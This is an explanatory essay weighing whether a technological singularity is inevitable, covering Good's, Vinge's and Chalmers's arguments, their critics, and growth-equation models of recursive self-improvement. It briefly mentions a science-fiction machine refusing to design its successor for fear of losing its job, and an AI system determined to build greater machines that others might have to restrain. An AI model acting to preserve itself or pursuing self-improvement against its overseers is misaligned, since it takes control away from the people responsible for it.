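# Is the Technological Singularity Inevitable? The Arguments from Self-Improvement, Probability and the Cosmos

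## What it means to call the singularity inevitable

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence improves so fast that it leaves human intelligence far behind. In the usual account, people build a machine that is good at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and the process repeats. Some writers treat the event as certain and argue only about its date. Others accept that machines may overtake people but doubt that runaway improvement would follow. The two camps often define both "singularity" and "inevitable" differently.

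The philosopher David Chalmers defines the main terms fairly exactly in *The Singularity* (2010). Human-level AI is an artificial system at least as capable as an average human across intellectual tasks. AI+ is a system more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. These definitions assume that the intelligence of different systems can be compared, which Chalmers admits someone might dispute. He judges intelligence only by behaviour, so a machine with superintelligent outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious.

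Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. It does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes loops in software, chip technology and chip production, the last of which is slowest because it requires new factories. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion, since each round might bring a smaller gain than the last.

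### Different events under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use and complained that many writers mix them. This matters here because evidence for a singularity in one sense is often not evidence for it in another.

Chalmers calls the intelligence explosion, an idea of the British statistician I. J. Good, the core meaning of "singularity". The word has that meaning here unless otherwise noted.

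In his 2005 book, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity more broadly, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Such a change could happen without any machine redesigning itself. His case rests on a claimed trend in technology as a whole, in which each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next. He dates the singularity to about 2045.

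The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" to mark a limit on prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls it a point where "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours would be driving events. To illustrate this, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play at its level.

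Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity ceases to be finite or well defined. To show how far this is from ordinary fast growth, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, compares the exponential function 2^t with the hyperbolic function 1/(1 − t). The exponential keeps doubling but is finite at every date. The hyperbolic function equals 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it passes every finite level before t = 1, where it has a vertical asymptote. Walsh adds that exponential growth in intelligence depends on the measuring scale, because it becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The vertical asymptote is still there on a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) also grows without limit as t approaches 1.

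Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two millennia of human population growth and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not believe in the infinity and used the equation to get attention. The population was still finite on that date. A fitted curve with an asymptote must stop describing the world by the date of the asymptote, but it gives little information about what happens instead.

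Hardly anyone defends the literal version for AI. Sandberg found few if any people who thought infinite progress plausible. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil Library copy), Kurzweil describes growth rates that stay finite but look vertical to the people living through them. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) uses "singularity" to mean infinite change in finite time, which he thinks physics probably forbids, and "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise far beyond human level, which physics may well allow. An objection to infinities therefore doesn't refute Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

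The remaining senses can support one another in mild forms and clash in strong ones. Yudkowsky (2007), in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast conflicts with the strong form of Vinge's view, that nobody can predict what such minds would do, and with the strong form of Good's, that progress would outpace the old trend. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in one definition. That is a reasonable summary of what people discuss, but anyone who calls all three inevitable needs an argument for each.

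### Where the claim of certainty comes from

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" in connection with technology was tentative. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which he wrote gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam did not mention machine intelligence, but Alan Turing had in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing as saying only that it "seems probable" that thinking machines would soon outstrip us.

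Good (1965) used a stronger word in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

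Good was less sure of everything else. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He rated it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. So he was certain of only one step, which starts well above human-level AI, with a machine that already beats the best humans at everything. No one built such a machine by the end of the century, which counts against Good's forecast of the date but not against his claim about what would "unquestionably" follow if one existed.

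Vinge's essay contains the most quoted sentence of this kind: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he took the "if" seriously. Just before that sentence, he discussed the possibility that machine minds are infeasible, or that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could have left the computers of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off and the runaway might never come. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

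Vinge argued that nobody could prevent a singularity if one is feasible, which does not mean that one is likely. Nobody could prevent a giant volcanic eruption next year, but one is still improbable. Hutter also wrote that a singularity may already be unavoidable, because politics can rarely hold back technology or markets, but he allowed on the same pages that engineering difficulties might stop the process early. Evidence that governments cannot enforce a ban supports the claim that a singularity cannot be prevented, but it does not show whether the self-improvement loop would work.

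Kurzweil comes closest to claiming certainty, at least as his critics read him. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he holds that his "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress, proves the singularity is inevitable and near. In his book *2062*, excerpted by Scroll.in, Walsh writes that proponents in general treat the event as "a logical certainty; the only question mark is when".

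This description doesn't fit the whole camp. Chalmers qualifies every premise of his argument with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at only "somewhere over one-half". *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a direct reply to Walsh, leans towards the singularity happening but accepts that it may not. Walsh's criticism better fits the habit of extending Good's confidence in one step, or Vinge's in another, to the entire forecast.

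### Four claims in one word

A person who calls the singularity inevitable may be asserting any of these:

- An intelligence explosion is possible. Neither physics nor the nature of intelligence rules it out.
- An intelligence explosion is almost certain once human-level AI exists. This is conditional inevitability.
- An intelligence explosion will almost certainly happen at some time, with no date given. This is eventual inevitability.
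- An intelligence explosion will happen soon, within years or a few decades.

Someone can accept any one of these and doubt the next, as a mountain guide might when judging the risk of an avalanche. She may agree that a slope could slide but doubt that a single skier would set it off. If she believes a skier would, she may still doubt that the slope will ever slide, because the area is closed and she sees no other trigger. And if she is sure that it will slide one winter, she can reasonably doubt that it will be this week.

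In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but argued that runaway growth was improbable. He therefore accepted more than the condition in conditional inevitability and rejected the consequence.

If an explosion will happen soon, then it will happen at some time, and if it will happen at some time, it is possible. Conditional inevitability is a separate claim, because it could be true even if nobody ever builds human-level AI. To turn it into a forecast, one has to multiply two probabilities: that someone builds the machine by the deadline, and that an explosion follows if they do. The forecast therefore can't be higher than the lower of the two. If Good's "more probable than not" means 60% and his "unquestionably" means 99%, the forecast is 0.60 × 0.99, or about 59%.

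### Degrees of belief, base rates and hazard rates

For an event that can happen at most once in a planet's history, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person expects the event given the evidence. Good thought of probability this way. According to Gizmodo's account of his reasoning, no evidence can change a belief held at 100%, so Good gave God's existence a small positive probability even though he did not believe in God.

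Taken literally, calling the singularity a logical certainty means that no experiment or failed forecast could count against it. Someone who is 95% confident that an intelligence explosion will happen puts the odds at 19 to 1. If new evidence is four times as likely in a world without an explosion as in a world with one, the odds fall to 19 to 4, or about 83%. No such evidence can lower a confidence of 100%, because the odds against start at zero, and multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

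"Near-certain" is a more workable standard, and here it means a probability of 95% or more. A forecaster whose 95% judgements are sound will still be wrong about once in 20 times. Ulam remembered that von Neumann, whose political forecasts had mostly been very good, thought a calamity soon after the Second World War was extremely likely. None came, but one miss cannot settle whether his confidence was unreasonable, though a long run of misses could.

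A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases, called the reference class. If 30 of 100 large dams opened on schedule, the base rate for punctual dams is 30%, and a sensible forecast for the next dam starts at 30% and changes as details come in. Choosing the reference class takes judgement, because the next dam is also a public project in a particular country and a job for a particular builder, and those classes may give quite different rates. An intelligence explosion has never happened on Earth, so the cases in any reference class for it are less comparable to it than past dams are to a new one. Good observed, in writing about information retrieval rather than AI forecasting, that estimating the probability of events that have never occurred requires nontrivial theory even in simple cases.

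A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. It relates the chance that the event happens soon to the chance that it happens eventually. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the event happens within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. At 1% a year, that chance is 18% after 20 years, 63% after a century and 95% after about 300 years. Near-certainty of an explosion within 20 years would require a constant hazard rate of roughly 14% a year. Two people could therefore both call the explosion inevitable even though their estimates of the chance that it happens next year differ by a factor of 14.

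## The argument that human-level AI leads to superintelligence

Good was confident that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an explosion because it could design a better machine than humans could. Since humans designed the first machine, its successor can surpass it and then design a better one still. Good had already made the point in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he said that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a good enough machine is designing a better one.

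This leaves out how people get to the first machine, how much better each successor is, and whether a machine that can build a successor will actually do so. Chalmers wrote the steps out separately, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the step that fails. His argument has three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be human-level AI before long.
- Extension: if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
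- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.

Chalmers qualifies each premise, and the conclusion that there will be superintelligence, with "absent defeaters". By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He set these limits cautiously, since he also thought "within years" a reasonable reading of "soon after". Someone who expects human-level AI in 2200 and superintelligence in 2260 can therefore accept the argument. If the extension and amplification premises are both nearly certain, superintelligence is nearly inevitable once human-level AI exists, absent defeaters. Predicting that superintelligence will arrive also requires the equivalence premise.

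### Getting to human-level AI

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He concludes that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original.

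Some philosophers deny that a simulated brain would understand anything, but the premise is only about behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer, so engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes. He gives more weight to the possibility that something nonphysical helps steer the brain. He sees little evidence for it but doesn't consider the matter settled.

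In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers offers a timetable based on what he calls "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allows another century for the remaining structure of the brain and one more for the body and its surroundings. These estimates don't support arguments that depend on human-level AI arriving within a few decades.

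Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may evolve on very few planets and that any observer would live on one of them, which is an observation selection effect. Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

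The AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a system in response to data, rather than from either of these routes. Chalmers had listed machine learning as a possible route, but he warned that every route had proved surprisingly difficult and that the long record of failed predictions about AI should make people less confident.

### From human level to beyond it

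Chalmers calls a method of building AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Programs almost always leave room for improvement, and researchers can give a learning algorithm more data or a better design. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, AI+ should follow soon after.

Human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend it to produce geniuses on demand. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. So brain emulation, the route that best supports the equivalence premise, gives little direct support to the extension premise. Chalmers replies that emulated brains running on fast hardware, or in large numbers, would help researchers find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it is a separate prediction about how research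 would go.

One of Walsh's six arguments against runaway growth, which he considers among the strongest, applies here. He distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's own intelligence. Systems that learned to recognise speech did not improve deep learning, the technique behind them; human researchers did, with a lot of effort. Walsh adds that people have the same limitation, since learning a skill is much easier than learning how to learn better in general. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who discusses all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that a superintelligent system would by definition surpass humans at AI research too, though he calls this objection probably the strongest of the six.

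The extension premise does not require a machine to improve itself. In the sentence that Walsh criticises, Chalmers writes that "we" will be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh attributes progress in deep learning largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which is a fair description of an extendible method. His objection is stronger against the amplification premise, which requires machines to do the designing. Yampolskiy's reply works there only if the machines are already better than humans at AI research. A system could beat the cleverest human at most intellectual tasks and still be a mediocre AI researcher. Walsh was writing in 2016, before AI systems did any noticeable part of that research.

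Walsh also argues that human intelligence is only one region of a scale that starts with cockroaches, so there is no reason for growth to run away once AI passes it. Yampolskiy suggests that human level is special because a human with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation that a computer can. But a cheap home computer with unlimited memory could do that too. A better reason to care about human level is that humans currently design AI, so the self-improvement loop closes when machines can take over that job.

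In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel write that the explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified system "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They note that a system able to do general household work might not qualify. Most people couldn't do AI research either, so the level of ability that triggers an explosion may be well above the average human ability in Chalmers's first premise.

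### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise depends mostly on the claim that any gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. Suppose an AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount δ. If the thesis holds, the AI+ can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, and that successor can do the same. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence, and δ can be defined as a ratio, such as 10%, to make sure they do.

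If the first machine's intelligence is 1 and each generation gains 10%, the level after n generations is 1.1^n. It passes 2 at the eighth generation, 10 at the 25th and 100 at the 49th, and it has no upper limit. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the level goes from 1.10 to 1.155 to 1.184 and never gets past about 1.21. In both cases every machine builds a better one. Good's reasoning shows only that each successor can be better, so it is consistent with both an explosion and a total gain of about 21%.

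According to Chalmers, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) that a series of increases reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because each machine must exceed the last by at least δ. This keeps the argument valid, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that every machine can build a successor at least δ better, which McDermott also doubted.

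Walsh observes that AI systems have tended to improve quickly at first and then stall. He writes that if each improvement is half as large as the last, the system never more than doubles its intelligence, which is true if the first improvement is no more than 50%. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. The last column of the table applies his series to the example above.

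| Generations | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | Gain shrinks as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| Unlimited | passes every level | about 1.21 | passes every level |

Yampolskiy is right that diminishing gains do not always imply a ceiling. But in his series, intelligence takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10^19 to reach 100 times the starting level. Growth this slow would not be an explosion unless the later generations took almost no time.

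Chalmers's argument works even if the thesis doesn't hold for all possible machines or for ever. With gains of 10% per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, and the gains can fade after that. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Without that link, machines could become vastly better programmers but hardly better scientists.

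Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with one example. He says the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He expects a 10% increase in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%.

The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the observational argument and raises two main objections. The first, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), is that the example covers only one moment, and an unusually favourable one, because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing. A thesis about dozens of generations needs evidence that high returns last. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. According to Thorstad, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design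 a computer. Thorstad also doubts that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything themselves.

Both charges seem right as far as the example goes. They leave the thesis with very little support, though they do not show that it is false. Thorstad has separate reasons to expect gains to shrink, including that good ideas get harder to find and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Chalmers had said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the thesis, because he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it.

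A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, tested Good's argument by applying the same reasoning to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would believe that conclusion. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. AI design may well be different, since engineers can enlarge or replace the machine that does the learning. But this difference has to be shown separately, because it doesn't follow from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

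### Speed as a substitute for intelligence

Even if gains in intelligence fade, machines might still get faster. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes two years of their work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... sums to four years, so in this model speed grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches. Physical limits would end the process before then. Chalmers thinks great speed combined with a large population of machines could produce something close to superintelligence, though he does not count speed alone as intelligence.

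Loosemore and Goertzel rely much more heavily on speed. They consider seven possible obstacles, including lack of investment, slow experiments and complex software, and find none serious. If a machine's software proves too complex for it to improve, they argue, it can develop faster hardware instead. Brain cells exchange signals roughly once every millisecond, and the two researchers consider a thousandfold speed-up from electronics a conservative estimate. An AI scientist at that speed might get from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They conclude that the move from a human-level system that understands its own design to an intelligence explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt".

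This claim is nearly as confident as Good's, but the event they predict is easier to reach. It requires only 100 to 1,000 times human level, speed counts towards that figure, and the rise could take a century. In the same article, they concede an "irreducible uncertainty", because so many factors interact that an unnoticed one might determine the pace.

Walsh's first argument is that speed does not amount to intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years. A simpler objection to the comparison is that Loosemore and Goertzel want to speed up a competent researcher, who would get a great deal done if a year's thinking took nine hours.

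The same researcher would still have to wait for experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel answer that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of research staff, never that natural processes are too slow. This may be true where scientists are scarce, but it is weaker evidence about laboratories where thinking has become a thousand times faster, because experiments could easily become the slow part. They acknowledge that their thousandfold estimate assumes this would not happen.

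Walsh's two remaining arguments concern limits. The first is that physics constrains any thinking machine, and there may be other limits on intelligence that nobody has identified. He accepts that humans may be far below these limits but sees little reason to assume it. Yampolskiy thinks the limits may be too far off to matter in practice, and Chalmers thinks evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the maximum. Walsh's second argument is that no amount of computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy convincingly replies that superintelligence doesn't require solving every problem. Humans can't solve undecidable problems either, but they are still far more intelligent than mice.

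### One mind against a civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that a mind's abilities depend on its body, upbringing, tools and culture, so improving only the brain soon stops helping. His evidence, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), was that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself. In his view, whole civilisations develop AI, and future AI systems would contribute to the joint effort much as people do. He added that self-improving loops already exist in science and industry, and that progress in them is roughly linear. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

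Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He pointed out that human brains differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. It would be a mistake to infer that no human can reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything human players had worked out over the centuries.

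The chimpanzee example is a good answer to Chollet's evidence from human brains. AlphaGo Zero is less persuasive as a model for AI research. Go has fixed rules, so the program could generate as much practice as it needed, while AI researchers have to run costly experiments to find out whether an idea works. Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between the two kinds of problem, although he acknowledged that someone might argue for one.

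Chollet claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and MIRI replied that world economic output does. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy. He also imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and guessed that AI might then advance only 50 times faster. Bottlenecks would cancel 95% of the speed-up in that case, but progress would still be dramatic. Bottlenecks can therefore exist without preventing an explosion, and how much they slow it has to be measured.

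Chollet's point about civilisation also exposes a weakness in Chalmers's induction, which requires the first machine in the sequence to be more intelligent than its creator. An AI+ has to surpass only the most intelligent human, but the creator of a modern AI system is a community of thousands of people with their tools and libraries. A machine can surpass each of them and still be less capable than all of them together. It could then help design its successor without being able to design a better machine by itself.

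Loosemore and Goertzel make an argument that can serve as a reply to Chollet, though they did not direct it at him. Once a machine becomes an expert in some field, its owners can copy it to create a community of experts. How quickly they can do so depends on how much hardware each copy needs. Yudkowsky suggests that human groups combine their abilities badly, citing a chess match in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of players who coordinated online. But one chess game is weak evidence about research laboratories, which divide up their work much better.

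Some of Chollet's 2017 essay is out of date. It described AI systems as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, but AI systems have since passed ARC-AGI-1, a basic test of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog (*10 posts tagged "francois-chollet"*), Chollet writes that a system that fails the test has almost no ability to adapt, and that one that passes has at least some. Yudkowsky said that he was answering Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. His reply gives good reasons to reject the word "impossibility", but it doesn't settle how likely an explosion is.

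### How certain the conclusion can be

A chain of premises is less certain than any one of them. If each of Chalmers's three premises has a 90% probability, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For the conclusion to reach 95%, each premise needs a probability of about 98%. This calculation doesn't assume that the premises are independent, because the second and third are already conditional on the step before. Conditional inevitability depends only on the second and third premises, so its probability is 81% if each is 90% likely and 95% if each is about 97.5% likely.

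The amplification premise itself depends on a long chain of steps. If a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations and each has a 99% chance of leading to the next, the whole sequence has only a 61% chance of success. One could reasonably expect the chance to rise along the way, since a process that has worked 30 times will probably work again, but it could also fall if the easiest improvements come first.

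A step is more likely to happen if several routes lead to it. If brain emulation has a 70% chance of producing human-level AI within some period, and machine learning has an independent 70% chance, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. The probability is lower if a single event, such as a war, could stop both. The equivalence premise is fairly robust because several routes lead to human-level AI, whereas the proportionality thesis has only speed as a comparable backup.

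The qualification "absent defeaters" makes even a near-certain conclusion conditional. In a review of a talk by Chalmers, published on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took the phrase to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". That reading would make the argument trivial, and Chalmers rules it out in the paper. A defeater stops systems from using an ability they have, so a failure of the proportionality thesis does not count as one. But he admits that the line is blurred, and he counts resource shortages as defeaters. If a lack of energy or money ended the self-improvement loop, his conclusion could still be true even though no superintelligence would exist.

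Suppose the conclusion is 95% certain if no defeater occurs, and there is an 80% chance that none does. The chance of superintelligence is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to build successors or might stop others from doing so. A believer could answer that one AI+ determined to build greater machines would make a singularity inevitable. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but if others already exist, they might be able to restrain it.

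One of the 26 commentaries, by the physicist Frank Tipler, argued for inevitability without any such condition. Tipler claimed that the laws of physics require the universe to collapse in a particular way that only artificial intelligence could bring about. Chalmers expected most physicists to dispute key parts of this. He added that AI of human level or below might bring about the collapse equally well, so even Tipler's physics would not guarantee superintelligence. By Chalmers's count, about four of the commentaries fully endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it.

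Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", and wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. These estimates are now dated. Sixteen years later, AI systems write working software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, and many of the people who build them expect human-level AI well before 2040. This progress makes the equivalence premise much easier to believe. It bears less directly on the proportionality thesis, which is about what happens when machines do the design work, because people did most of the design work behind this progress.

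## When self-improvement runs away and when it levels off

Many technologies help to improve themselves. Engineers have used computer chips to design better chips for decades without causing an explosion, partly because people and factories still do much of the work. AI could take over nearly all the work of producing its successor. Even then, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think Good went too far in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because each round of improvement may achieve less than the last if ideas get harder to find or some essential input runs short. Whether the process runs away depends on how much each gain speeds up the next.

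### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often model the loop with a single equation. If A is the capability of an AI system, measured on some numerical scale, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, then

dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k sets the initial pace, and p is the growth exponent. At p = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so its percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, doubling the capability less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the last one took. These times add up to a finite total, so A passes every finite level by a fixed date, the vertical asymptote.

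Capability keeps rising even when p is below 1. At p = 1/2 it eventually grows as the square of time, and at p = 0 it rises by the same amount every year. Modellers describe growth that ends at a ceiling by subtracting a second term that starts small and eventually cancels the first, just as overcrowding eventually stops an animal population from growing.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

A common way to work out p starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. It grows according to

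dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, since two teams may chase the same idea. With λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.6, the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve falls to 2^−0.6, or about 66%, of its previous value each time software efficiency doubles.

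A fixed team of human researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. AI companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more computing power. Full automation would supply labour in another way: if AI researchers need half as much computing power to run, a company can run twice as many on the same machines. With C as the available computing power, research labour becomes L = C × A, and Jones's equation turns into

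dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.6, p is 1.15. When software efficiency doubles, the doubled workforce would make progress 1.68 times as fast, but harder ideas reduce that speed to 66% of what it would otherwise be, so the growth rate ends up 11% higher. With β = 0.9, p is 0.85. Harder ideas then reduce the speed to 54% instead, and the growth rate ends up 10% lower. The table shows how far software efficiency has risen in each case if the first doubling takes one year.

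| Time since the start | β = 0.9 (p = 0.85) | Exponential growth (p = 1) | β = 0.6 (p = 1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.7 times | 4 times | 4.3 times |
| 5 years | 18 times | 32 times | 94 times |
| 9 years | 97 times | 512 times | 2.3 million times |
| 10 years | 139 times | 1,024 times | 5 trillion times |
| 11 years | 195 times | 2,048 times | past the asymptote |

After two years, the runaway case is only 16% ahead of the case that slows down. Distinguishing them at that stage would require much better measurements of AI progress than exist today.

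Researchers usually report a different number, the returns to software research, r, which is λ divided by β. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the two cases above, r is 1.25 and 0.83. Both r and the growth exponent, p, are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but they can otherwise differ a great deal. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, r is 3 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, r is still 3 but p is only 1.2, so the acceleration is much gentler.

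### The time each generation takes

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the chip-designing machines whose speed doubles in 2 years, then 1, then 0.5, and so on, approaching infinity at four years. Their progress follows the growth equation with an exponent of 2, which assumes that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). But real progress in chips has required more and more researchers and money.

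It also assumes that a round of improvement can be as short as the arithmetic requires. But someone has to design, build and test a system before it can help with its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the time this takes, called the generation time, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He proved that when capability rises in separate rounds, it can have a vertical asymptote only if the generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total while the total gain grows without limit.

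Capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit in before it, because finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount, give a finite total. For infinitely many rounds to fit, the generation time, which is how long each round takes, must shrink towards zero fast enough. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the finite gains are. If generation times do shrink fast enough, adding the same amount each round is enough to make capability infinite by a fixed date.

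Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such changes improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades.

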